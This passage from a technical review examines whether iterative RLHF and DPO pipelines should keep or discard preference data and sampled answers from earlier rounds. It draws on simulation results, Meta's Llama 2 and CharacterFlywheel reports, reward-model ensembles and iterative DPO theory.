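Old comparisons may have done so well because the policy returns to the original fine-tuned model at the start of every round, and that model wrote the answers in the first batch. In round four, the policy therefore starts by writing answers like the oldest ones in the dataset and only later moves towards answers like the newest. A policy that continued from the previous round's weights would start close to the newest batch, and the oldest comparisons would probably help it less. Wolf and colleagues used this reset with all three data rules, so their result applies most directly to teams that retrain from the same starting model, as Anthropic did.

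Accumulation also gave the reward model about four times as many updates, because every run made five passes through its data. Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model for four passes instead of one did not change the gold score of the resulting policy, whereas one pass through four times as much data raised it substantially. If the same holds here, training longer on the newest 1,000 comparisons would not have closed the gap.

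The batches may also have been too small to use alone. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size they tried were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Replacement and sampling never trained the reward model on more than 1,000, while accumulation reached 2,000 in the second round, when it took the lead. The threshold may differ for other models, and the reward models in the four-round experiment clearly learned something useful from 1,000 comparisons. But discarding data does the most harm when each batch is this small. Anthropic's helpfulness batches and Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2 were well above the threshold.

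### How much more data is worth

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a more exact account of the value of size. They model the policy as choosing among answers whose true quality follows a bell curve. The best of $m$ random answers is about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations better than the average one, which grows very slowly with $m$. A set of $M$ comparisons carries information about at most $2M$ answers. However well the reward model learns, the policy's expected gain in true reward, $\Delta$, therefore satisfies

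$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving the policy further helps only until $K$ reaches the logarithm of the amount of data. Beyond that point, the team needs more comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score achievable with each proxy. With error-free labels, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It also fitted well when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

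On this curve, a team that accumulates 1,000 comparisons per round gets 51% of its four-round gain from the second round, 29% from the third and 20% from the fourth. Gains should therefore shrink as the dataset grows, even if old comparisons are worth exactly as much as new ones.

Fresh data alone would produce nearly the same pattern. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning the gold score follows $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. Suppose a team splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, with the same constants every time. Each stage then contributes $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, and the total is

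$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

After $k$ rounds, the rounds beyond the first have added $\beta d\log k$, so the second, third and fourth rounds bring 50%, 29% and 21% of the four-round gain. The two explanations predict almost identical curves, so the plateau after three rounds doesn't show which is right. Many of the methods Wolf and colleagues tried kept the reward model's dataset at 1,000 comparisons, so growth in data is unlikely to be the whole cause. But they restarted the policy in each round, whereas the formula assumes that it continues from the previous round.

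The curve for dataset size also suggests that accumulation can still help at a larger scale. Increasing the dataset from 100,000 to 400,000 comparisons brings about four fifths of the gain from increasing it from 1,000 to 4,000. This is only a rough guide to the value of old batches, because Aouad and colleagues drew all their answers from one fixed model, so none of their data was out of date. They also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, while accumulation in the four-round experiment added answers to the same prompts.

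A reward model trained on 4,000 fresh comparisons from the latest policy would settle the matter. If it did no better than the model trained on the accumulated set, the 3,000 old comparisons would be as good as new ones. If it did much better, the old comparisons would be less useful because of their age, an effect hidden by the larger size of the accumulated set. This missing experiment matters more to a team deciding how many new labels to buy than to one that has already paid for its old labels and is choosing between 4,000 comparisons of mixed age and 1,000 new ones.

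### What the simulation leaves out

The four-round experiment used very small models. Its reward model has 70 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the 70-billion-parameter models from which Meta builds its reward models. This could bias the result in either direction. A small model may struggle to fit old and new answers together, which would favour replacement, but it may also generalise poorly from 1,000 examples, which would favour accumulation.

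A more serious limitation is that one gold model labelled all four batches, so the standard of preference never changed. With human judges, the guidelines may change, the pool of annotators may turn over, and people may come to dislike a habit they used to reward. In this simulation, an old comparison could become less relevant but never wrong, so the experiment leaves out one of the main reasons for discarding old data. Gao and colleagues also point out that all such simulations fail to capture the difference between the labels people give and what they actually want.

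The result is good evidence that old comparisons are worth keeping when batches are small, labels are consistent and the policy restarts each round. It is much weaker evidence that a team with large batches, changing guidelines and a policy that continues from its previous weights should keep them.

### Keeping old reward models instead

A team can also carry earlier preferences forward by keeping the reward models from previous rounds. In round $k$ it has models $r_1,\dots,r_k$, each trained on its own round's batch, and has to turn them into one score. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

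$$r_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i \qquad\quad r_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i \qquad\quad \phi_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_i$$

The mean and the minimum combine the scores of the separate models in an ensemble. The third formula averages the models' weights, $\phi_i$, into a single reward model.

Taking the minimum of the reward models' scores can keep an old error from returning in later rounds. Suppose the first reward model overrates answers that begin by praising the user's question. The next policy produces many such answers, judges reject them, and the second reward model learns to score them low. By the fourth round the policy no longer produces them, so the newest batch has no examples, and a reward model trained on that batch alone may overrate them again. The minimum still reflects the second model's low score, while the mean only dilutes the error. The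 drawback is that if any old model wrongly gives a new kind of answer a low score, the minimum will be low too.

The scores also need a common scale. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score of one model changes none of its predictions, but its score would then almost never be the minimum. When comparing reward models, Gao and colleagues removed this arbitrary offset by shifting each model's scores so that the starting policy's average was zero.

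Earlier work had shown that ensembles can help within a single round. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 sampled answers, ranking them by the lowest of the five scores prevented overoptimisation even with a quarter of the labels wrong, and so did a score that subtracts a penalty when the models disagree. The mean score did not prevent it when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalised score reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to stop it completely.

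*WARM* (Rame, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) proposed averaging the weights of several fine-tuned reward models as another defence against overoptimisation. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, whereas an ensemble of four must compute four scores for every answer the policy generates during training.

An ensemble of reward models from different rounds differs from the ensembles Coste and colleagues used, where every member was trained on the full dataset because training on less data made the members worse. In the four-round experiment, each member was trained only on its own round's 1,000 comparisons, which came from a different policy than the other members' data. Averaging can cancel random errors that differ from model to model, but it is less suited to a case where three of the four models are scoring unfamiliar answers.

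The results fit this concern. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither the ensemble mean nor the averaged weights clearly beat the latest reward model. All these methods improved on the first round, but none matched accumulating the data. With 160-million-parameter models, the ensemble mean and minimum improved substantially and came close to accumulation by the fourth round. Wolf and colleagues conclude that larger reward models benefit more from combination. This is plausible, since a larger model should generalise better to answers from other rounds, but two very small sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

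Accumulation remained the most reliable choice at both sizes. Its drawback is reward model training time, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A team that still has its old comparisons has little reason to switch to combining old reward models. Combining them would be more useful to a team that kept the models but had to delete the data, for example because it contained users' private conversations.

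### Successive reward models at Meta

Meta's work on social chat characters used human judges and much larger models. Nie and colleagues trained a series of cumulative reward models, starting from Llama 3.1 70B, and tested each on several batches of comparisons. The tables below give the share of comparisons on which each reward model agreed with the annotators. Each model is named after the date of the latest batch in its training data, and its accuracy on that batch is in bold. All dates are from 2024.

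In static chat, annotators judged the final answers in existing conversations:

| Reward model | 23 Sept batch | 18 Oct batch | 18 Nov batch | 29 Dec batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Sept | **0.725** | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 | 0.652 |
| 18 Oct | 0.715 | **0.721** | 0.557 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| 18 Nov | 0.732 | 0.743 | **0.725** | 0.619 | 0.720 |
| 29 Dec | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | **0.742** | 0.746 |

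In interactive chat, annotators talked to the character themselves and judged its answers turn by turn:

| Reward model | 23 Sept batch | 18 Oct batch | 18 Nov batch | 29 Dec batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Sept | **0.608** | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.573 |
| 18 Oct | 0.634 | **0.644** | 0.510 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 18 Nov | 0.645 | 0.624 | **0.628** | 0.546 | 0.632 |
| 29 Dec | 0.644 | 0.631 | 0.648 | **0.669** | 0.650 |

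The figures to the right of the bold ones show that reward models did poorly on batches Meta collected after training them. The September model agreed with annotators on 72.5% of static comparisons from its own latest batch but only 57.2% from the next one, less than a month later. On interactive chat, its agreement fell to 50.3%, no better than guessing. Adding a new batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by an average of 14.7 percentage points for static chat and 12.7 points for interactive chat, so a team in Meta's position needs to keep collecting data.

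The figures to the left of the bold ones show what happened to accuracy on older batches as the training set grew. The usual summary of this is backward transfer, the effect of learning something new on performance at something learned earlier. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, define it for a sequence of $T$ tasks as

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\big)$$

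where $R_{j,i}$ is accuracy on task $i$ after the model has learned tasks 1 to $j$. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means that later training improved earlier skills. With Meta's batches as the tasks, $T$ is 4, and the formula compares the bottom row with the bold figures:

$$\text{BWT}_{\text{static}}=\frac{(0.742-0.725)+(0.735-0.721)+(0.754-0.725)}{3}=+0.020$$

$$\text{BWT}_{\text{interactive}}=\frac{(0.644-0.608)+(0.631-0.644)+(0.648-0.628)}{3}=+0.014$$

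Later batches thus raised accuracy on earlier ones by one or two percentage points on average. The final model did worse only on the October batch of interactive chat, where its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Nie and colleagues call these results "limited backward transfer" and take them to mean that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences.

Differences this small are hard to measure with noisy labels. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Training on pairs with unanimous labels raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on test pairs where all three agreed, but accuracy stayed at 59.0% on test pairs with one randomly chosen label. Similar noise could hide a real improvement of a few points on the older batches, so it is safer to conclude only that the new data did not noticeably reduce accuracy on them.

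The positive values don't prove that reward models don't forget, because Meta's final reward model had all the old batches in its training data. Its accuracy on them shows that one model can learn from old and new comparisons together, but not what it would have lost without the old ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato designed the measure for a model that trains on one task after another and sees each example once. In their test on rotated images of digits, an ordinary network that learned 20 tasks in sequence had a backward transfer of −0.08 after one pass through each task and −0.40 after five. Their own method, which stores some old examples and blocks updates that would hurt performance on them, scored +0.05 and −0.02.

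In the last column, accuracy on all data rose from 65.2% to 74.6% for static chat and from 57.3% to 65.0% for interactive chat. But the December model had trained on all the batches in this column, while the September model had never trained on three of them. Much of the rise comes from this wider coverage, so the column doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping old data.

The report has no reward model that discards old data, such as one trained on the December batch alone. Comparing that model's accuracy on the December batch with 74.2% for static chat and 66.9% for interactive chat would show whether old comparisons help a reward model judge current answers. Testing it on the three earlier batches would show how much accuracy it loses there by discarding them. That loss would matter only if the policy might return to older kinds of answers, or if users still send the kinds of prompts that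 appear mainly in the older batches.

A reward model that is accurate on every batch can still fail once a policy trains against it, as happened with version 12 of Meta's chat model. The lack of conflict between batches may also depend on how Meta collected them. Nie and colleagues attribute it to keeping the annotation guidelines consistent, with only minimal changes as the product developed. The human judges therefore had a fairly stable standard, much as the gold model did in the simulation.

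## Fine-tuning on sampled answers and the Llama 2 regression

Besides comparisons, each round can produce model answers scored by the reward model, and a team can fine-tune the next version on the best of them. Meta did this for Llama 2, at first using only samples from the preceding version. The third version was worse at rhyming verse than earlier ones, so Meta began adding the best samples from all earlier versions. This is the best-known report of harm from discarding old data, but Meta published no measurements of the regression, and the discarded data were sampled answers, not human comparisons.

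### From scored samples to training targets

*Llama 2* calls the method rejection sampling fine-tuning. Each round has four steps:

1. The latest model writes $K$ answers to each prompt.
2. The best reward model available at the time scores them.
3. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt becomes the training target.
4. Meta fine-tunes a model to reproduce the targets, much as it would with answers written by people.

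"Rejection sampling" is a slightly misleading name for picking the highest-scoring of several answers, which is also known as best-of-n. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that in statistics, the term means accepting samples at random so that the accepted ones follow a chosen distribution.

The selection is stronger than it may look. Suppose that no two answers have the same score, and let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's answers that score lower than $y$. If fine-tuning reproduces the winners perfectly, the new model's distribution is approximately

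$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\;\approx\;K\,F(y)^{K-1}\,\pi(y\mid x)$$

With $K=10$, an answer that beats 90% of the others becomes about four times as likely, while a middling answer becomes about 50 times less likely. A second round picks the best of ten answers from a model that already writes best-of-ten answers, which is equivalent to picking the best of 100 from the original model. A third round makes it the best of 1,000. If a team instead pools the winners from all three rounds, a third of its training targets are only the best of ten from the original model.

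Keeping old samples risks training the model to copy their faults, whereas a comparison between two poor answers can still correctly teach a reward model which is better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its data in the early rounds, and wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. A team that pools old samples needs to apply its newest filters to them.

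Replacing old samples takes a lot of compute. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of generating ten candidate answers for each of 100,000 prompts, a million in total, to get 100,000 training examples.

### What happened to the third version

Meta numbered its five versions of Llama 2-Chat RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V3, it fine-tuned each version only on answers sampled from the previous one. The models kept improving overall, and V3 was the first to beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety, as scored by Meta's own reward models. But some abilities got worse. Meta's only example is that V3 struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming lines in poems.

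For later versions, Meta added top-performing samples from all earlier rounds, including those used for V1 and V2. *Llama 2* reports that this improved performance considerably and "effectively addressed" the problems.

It's hard to know how much weight to give this. Meta noticed the regression through qualitative analysis, and doesn't say how many poems anyone read or how much worse they were. By V4, Meta also had more comparisons, better reward models and more prompts. Pooling would also have made the training set larger, which might have helped even if old samples were no better than new ones. Nobody has published a run that adds old samples and changes nothing else.

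Meta also does not say how it chose the "top-performing" samples. Scores from different reward models are not on the same scale, so a team would have to rescore old answers with the current reward model before ranking them against new ones. Few old answers will remain if the team then keeps only the best answer to each prompt across all rounds, but most will remain if it keeps each round's best answers for that round's own prompts.

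The regression happened even though Meta kept all its human comparisons for the reward model. A reward model can only choose among the answers it receives, so if none of V2's $K$ poems rhymes well, the winner won't either, however much the reward model has learned about verse. Meta describes starting each version from the base model, so V3 had no obvious way to acquire V2's skill except through these sampled answers. The regression may therefore have come less from overwriting an existing skill than from training V3 on V2's imperfect answers.

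### Three possible causes

Meta left the causes of the regression to future research. At least three explanations fit what it reported, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What a team would observe | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Lost coverage: the newest samples included few rhyming poems because few prompts asked for them | Losses on tasks that had become rare in the data | Good answers to the missing prompts, whether old or new |
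| Narrowing: repeated selection left the model with fewer ways of answering | Answers to the same prompt become more alike | Older answers, or several winners per prompt |
| Reward model error: the reward model preferred poems that rhymed badly | Scores for poems rise while readers like them less | More comparisons of poems |

*Llama 2* contains some evidence against narrowing. Meta took ten creative and ten factual prompts, sampled 25 answers to each at a range of temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is), and measured how much the wording overlapped. Over successive RLHF versions, answers to factual prompts became more alike, but answers to creative prompts such as "Write a poem" stayed about as varied as before RLHF. This doesn't rule out narrowing, because poems with different wording could still all fail to rhyme.

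Reward model error could produce a sudden regression. Suppose 99% of the original model's poems rhyme well, but the reward model always scores a poem that doesn't rhyme higher. With $K=10$, a rhyming poem wins only if all ten rhyme, which happens 90% of the time ($0.99^{10}$). A model trained on those winners rhymes in 90% of its poems, its successor in 37%, and the third version almost never. Training the third version on equal parts of the winners from all three rounds would raise its rate to only about 42%. Old samples would reduce the effect of such an error without eliminating it, so if this was the cause, better reward models were probably a large part of Meta's fix.

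Real reward models are rarely so consistently wrong, but the method does little to correct their errors. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* argues that fine-tuning on winners alone never directly penalises a recurring mistake, and that repeated rounds can pull the model towards whatever the scorer rates highly. This is an argument about the mechanism, not an experimental result.

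The best-documented parallel for lost coverage comes from Llama 3. Meta had earlier versions of the model grade sampled code answers for correctness and style, and kept only those with a perfect score. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts. Meta solved this by revising the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, which restored those prompts without their original answers.

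The same thing could easily have happened to Llama 2's poems. Its annotators' prompts grew more complex over time, and a request for a short rhyming poem is fairly simple. But Meta doesn't say which prompts it used to sample answers for each version, so this is a guess. A team that saw a similar regression could test this explanation with little effort by having the latest model answer the old prompts and fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers. If the skill returned, the missing prompts were the cause. If it returned only after fine-tuning on the old answers, narrowing or reward model error would be more likely.

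### The comparison with game-playing agents

Meta compares its remedy to two projects that trained agents to play StarCraft. In *Growing Up Together* (2019), Synnaeve, Gehring and colleagues trained a population of agents through self-play, in which agents learn by playing against each other. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained the agent AlphaStar against a league of current and past versions.

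DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about the second project, explains the problem with rock-paper-scissors. If an agent favours rock, its successor learns to play paper, the next scissors, and the one after that rock again. Each version beats the one before, yet the agent makes no progress. Playing against a mixture of all past versions breaks the cycle, because an agent that switches to scissors still has to face rock.

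Vinyals and colleagues measured this kind of forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions. Plain self-play produced agents that had a high overall rating but forgot more, which resembles what Meta saw in V3. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar precaution at OpenAI, whose Dota 2 agent played 80% of its training games against the latest version and 20% against past ones. The choice of past opponents also adapted to the agent's progress, because the oldest versions were too weak to be useful while it was improving quickly.

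The analogy is weaker than it first appears because past versions play different roles in the two cases. A past opponent exposes a weakness, but the agent must find its own way to win, whereas a model fine-tuned on past answers learns to imitate them. Rock-paper-scissors cycles also can't arise under a fixed reward model, because it scores all answers to a prompt on a single scale.

Another part of DeepMind's account is closer to the Llama 2 case. Simple reinforcement learning concentrates on the strategies that are easier to improve. The others then look worse and worse because the agent has stopped practising them. To counter this, DeepMind penalised AlphaStar for departing too far from a policy trained on human games. For a language model, the equivalent would be to keep a fixed set of good examples in every round. These examples needn't come from the model's own past versions.

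### What later projects did with their samples

Some later projects pool samples across rounds, as Meta came to do with Llama 2. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) collects 2,048 high-scoring best-of-32 answers in each round and fine-tunes the current model on them to get the next. It then fine-tunes the starting model on the answers collected during these rounds, adding methods to limit forgetting. *EvolveSearch* (2025), which trains an agent to search for information, combines records of successful searches from current and previous rounds and keeps those with the most tool calls, so an old record can displace a new one that has fewer.

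Meta put more emphasis on fresh samples for Llama 3. In each round, it typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the latest chat model, which was usually the best checkpoint from the previous round but sometimes the best one for a particular capability. For coding prompts, it used a separate code expert model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't say whether samples from earlier rounds stayed in the fine-tuning data, so Llama 3 isn't a clear example of discarding them.

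Choosing a model for each capability removes one of the main reasons to keep old samples, because a different model can generate the answers for prompts where the newest general model has become worse. If Meta had done this for Llama 2, V1 could have generated the poems for V3's training set and V2 everything else. Meta would have got V1's skill on current prompts without bringing back V1's other answers.

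Sampled answers were also just one of several sources of fine-tuning data for Llama 3. The data included more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, and only 18.8% of the multilingual data came from rejection sampling. The rest of the multilingual data was translated reasoning problems, data converted from other language tasks and a small amount written by people. Meta adjusted the mix in every round according to topic, complexity and quality, so a skill didn't depend on how often it appeared in the latest samples.

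Even fresh self-generated data did not always help. Early on, training the largest Llama 3 model on its own code brought no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. Meta addressed this by running the code and using the results to correct and filter the answers. For code, independently checking whether an answer works may help more than keeping a larger archive of old answers.

CharacterFlywheel, Meta's project on social chat characters, has the clearest rule for refreshing samples. Nie and colleagues rebuilt the rejection sampling dataset for every new model, using prompts from the most recent user traffic. For each prompt, they picked the most suitable model from a pool that included 405-billion-parameter versions too costly to deploy. They sampled several answers and kept the best one if its score passed a threshold. They wanted the data to stay close to the prompts the deployed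 model would receive and the answers it would write.

An experiment on a later stage of their training supports using recent prompts. When they ran reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint, engagement depth (how much active users engage) was 10.6% higher with prompts from the latest model's traffic than with prompts from earlier versions' traffic, and the share of users who engaged was 1.6% higher. Each prompt includes the conversation so far, with the model's earlier replies, so an old prompt can be out of date even when the user's request isn't. The experiment didn't test old sampled answers as fine-tuning targets.

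The threshold could cause the same kind of loss as Llama 3's strict code filter, because a prompt drops out of the dataset if none of its answers scores high enough. Nie and colleagues found that reward scores on different prompts often reflect style or conversation length rather than difficulty, so a single threshold might remove some kinds of conversation more than others. They balance the prompts, for example by limiting any one character to 3% of conversations, but only before applying the threshold.

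CharacterFlywheel combines fresh samples with safety examples, tool-use examples, fixes for specific failures and the data Meta had used to fine-tune Llama 3.1. It keeps the Llama 3.1 data, much of which consists of answers written by earlier Llama models, to maintain general abilities. The project thus replaces its chat samples in every round but reuses a fixed set of old answers for skills that recent chats rarely exercise.

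## Which rounds' pairs to use in iterative DPO

Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on comparisons from every round, but ran DPO mainly on the most recent batches. In the main theory of repeated preference training, each round learns from all past pairs, while many DPO pipelines train only on pairs from the latest model. No published experiment seems to compare these two approaches with everything else held constant. The closest experiments suggest that most pairs should be fresh, and that including a modest share of older ones does little harm and sometimes helps.

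### Why the reward model and DPO may need different data

For Llama 3, Meta collected each new batch of preference pairs with its best models from earlier rounds. It favoured the newest batches for DPO because their pairs better match the policy being trained. It published no figures comparing this choice with others and didn't say how many older pairs it kept.

A comparison of two poor answers can still be useful for training a reward model, but DPO changes the probabilities of the answers themselves, which must add up to one. Suppose that for a given prompt the policy writes answer C 98% of the time, and answers A and B 1% of the time each. An old pair ranks A above B. DPO can fit this pair by making B a hundred times rarer, which frees less than one percentage point of probability and leaves C about as common as before. If C is a bad answer, training on the old pair doesn't directly correct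 it.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) contains a general version of this argument. If a bad answer with probability $p$ never appears as the rejected answer in any pair, DPO can reach its minimum loss without reducing $p$, and the best answer's probability then can't exceed $1-p$. Sampling from the current policy helps because bad answers that the policy generates often are more likely to appear in a pair. The argument treats each answer separately, whereas a real network generalises from A and B to similar answers. Old pairs therefore still have some value for DPO, but they give only indirect information about C.

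The preferred answer in an old pair may also be poor by current standards. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that the average score a fixed reward model gave to sampled answers rose over three successive rounds, from −6.57 to −5.28 to −4.31. With gains like these, the winner of a first-round pair could easily be worse than a typical third-round answer, but DPO would still raise the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

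Under Meta's rule, preferences dropped from DPO could still influence the policy. Meta trained the reward model on all the old comparisons and used it to select many of the answers for fine-tuning each new policy before DPO. A team that runs DPO directly on human labels has no reward model to carry old preferences forward this way. If it also restarts from the original weights, dropping old pairs from DPO means losing almost everything the model learned from them.

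### The theoretical case for keeping every pair

The most developed argument for accumulation is in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. It starts from the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of an answer:

$$r^*(x,y)=\langle \theta^*,\phi(x,y)\rangle$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ lists the features and $\theta^*$ gives the weight judges put on each. Each round, the team finds the weights that make all the choices recorded so far most probable. It then computes the best policy for the resulting reward under the usual KL penalty.

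How far to trust the estimated weights depends on which differences the past comparisons have covered. A matrix keeps track of this. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

$$\Sigma = \lambda I+\sum_{\text{past pairs}}\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)^{\top}$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. If two policies' average features differ by a vector $v$, the uncertainty about which policy has the higher reward is proportional to $\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$. This is small in directions where many past pairs differed and large in directions where few did.

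Suppose that the only features are politeness and accuracy. The first round has 10,000 pairs that differ only in politeness, by one unit, and the second has 10,000 that differ only in accuracy, also by one unit. With $\lambda=1$, the uncertainty about each feature is about 0.01. If the team drops the first batch, the uncertainty about accuracy stays at 0.01, but the uncertainty about politeness rises to 1. Each pair can only add to $\Sigma$, so in this theory extra data never makes the estimate less certain.

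The team also uses the matrix to choose what to compare next. One answer in each new pair comes from the best policy so far. The other comes from a second policy, chosen to differ from the first where uncertainty is greatest, within a limit on the KL divergence between them. A team that discarded its earlier comparisons would keep collecting labels on questions it had already settled.

Dong and colleagues state the resulting theorem informally. Ignoring constants and logarithms, collecting $d/\epsilon^2$ pairs in each of $d$ rounds, or $d^2/\epsilon^2$ in total, produces with high probability at least one policy within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value of the RLHF objective. Halving the allowed error takes four times as many pairs per round but no more rounds. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the last policy is the one within $\epsilon$, so the algorithm ends by choosing among all rounds'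 policies with a validation set.

This result shows what accumulation can achieve, but it does not show that training only on the newest pairs must do worse. It also depends on the labels in every round reflecting the same $\theta^*$. If judges liked long answers in the first round but dislike them by the fourth, the fit to all the data averages the two standards and may match neither.

The features must also be able to express the true reward exactly. If they can, the same weights are correct for all answers, so where the answers came from affects only how precise the estimate is. Ackermann and colleagues assume the opposite, so old answers pull the fit away from what suits the new ones. Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on model size. Neither side has tested this for DPO, where the policy itself has to represent the reward.

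Even under the favourable assumptions, keeping all the data isn't enough, because old pairs can't make up for good answers that no round sampled. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, describe a "passive" form of online DPO that samples pairs from the current policy and adds them to a growing dataset. If the starting model almost never writes a certain good answer, the number of rounds this procedure needs to find it may grow exponentially as the KL penalty gets weaker. A method called XPO also keeps the growing dataset but adds a loss term that encourages exploration.

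### RLHF Workflow: accumulation on paper

Dong and colleagues turned the theory into an open recipe for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

1. Run DPO on any initial dataset plus the pairs from all earlier rounds, with the fine-tuned starting model as the reference.
2. Sample answers to a new set of prompts from the resulting policy, half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7.
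3. Rank the answers to each prompt with a reward model, and make a pair from the best and the worst.
4. Add these pairs to the collection.

The best and worst answers stand in for the theory's two policies. Nobody can compute the uncertainty exactly for a large network, so the recipe instead maximizes the difference in quality between the two answers.

The experiment ran for three rounds, each with 20,000 new prompts and 16 sampled answers per prompt. A reward model trained on public preference datasets labelled the answers in place of human judges. The same model was used in all three rounds, so the standard of preference stayed fixed, as the theorem requires. If the reward had many independent features, the theorem would require far more than three rounds.

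The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model judges a model's answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled score adjusts the win rate for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 10.2 | 5.6 | 7.69 |
| One-shot DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 8.17 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 8.46 |

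The gain from 22.5 to 31.3 is large, but it does not show that accumulation is the right rule, because no run used iterative DPO with a different rule for old pairs. The two runs also used different data. One-shot DPO learned from an existing dataset, while iterative DPO collected pairs over multiple rounds, using the policy's own answers and labels from a separate reward model.

The separate reward model may account for a good part of the gain. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared one-shot and iterative DPO starting from the same comparisons, using models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and a gold reward model as the judge. Iterative DPO performed better, and they traced part of its lead to the separate preference model, which judged new answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did.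 They then used this model's probabilities as softer labels for the original pairs, with no new answers from the policy. This method performed comparably to iterative DPO with about 42% less training time, so better labels on old pairs can sometimes provide much of the benefit of fresh pairs.

It is also unclear whether the released recipe trained on the accumulated data. To save time, Dong and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead of restarting. They write that the training data was then the same but "of a different order", and that this halved the training time. Retraining on all the data so far in each round would take 20,000, 40,000 and then 60,000 pairs, or 120,000 in total. Training on each batch only in its own round would take 60,000, which would explain the halved time. The third round therefore probably trained on the third batch alone, and the first two batches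 affected it only through the model it started from.

If so, the recipe accumulates data only in the sense that one chain of models was trained on every pair. Dong and colleagues report no loss of performance compared with restarting on all the data. That would be the closest yet to a direct comparison of the two rules, but they give no numbers, and the starting weights changed along with the data.

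### Training only on the newest pairs

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses each preference pair in only one round. $M_1$ is trained on pairs generated by $M_0$, $M_2$ starts from $M_1$ and is trained on pairs generated by $M_1$, and so on.

Their main experiment used about 7,500 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions per problem. Each preference pair matched a solution with the right final answer (preferred) against one with a wrong answer (rejected), and there were 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. The loss was DPO plus a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred solution. Accuracy rose from 55.6% before training to 73.1% after the first round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three.

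Pang and colleagues also ran a single round with twice as many pairs, all from the original model, to check whether the second round's gain came simply from having more data. This run reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% for two rounds. Doubling the pairs from the original model therefore added 1.7 percentage points to the first round's result, while using the same number of newer pairs in a second round added 4.9. This is good evidence for collecting fresh pairs, but it doesn't show that the old ones should be discarded, because no second-round run trained on both batches. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* acknowledges that including pairs from earlier rounds might improve the results further and leaves the question to future work.

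Old pairs might have been useful here because DPO needs wrong solutions to reject, and the model made fewer mistakes as it improved. For the third and fourth rounds, the team raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, hoping to get enough wrong solutions. The first two batches already contained many, and their labels would still have been correct, since a wrong answer to a maths problem stays wrong. But many of these would have been mistakes the model no longer made.

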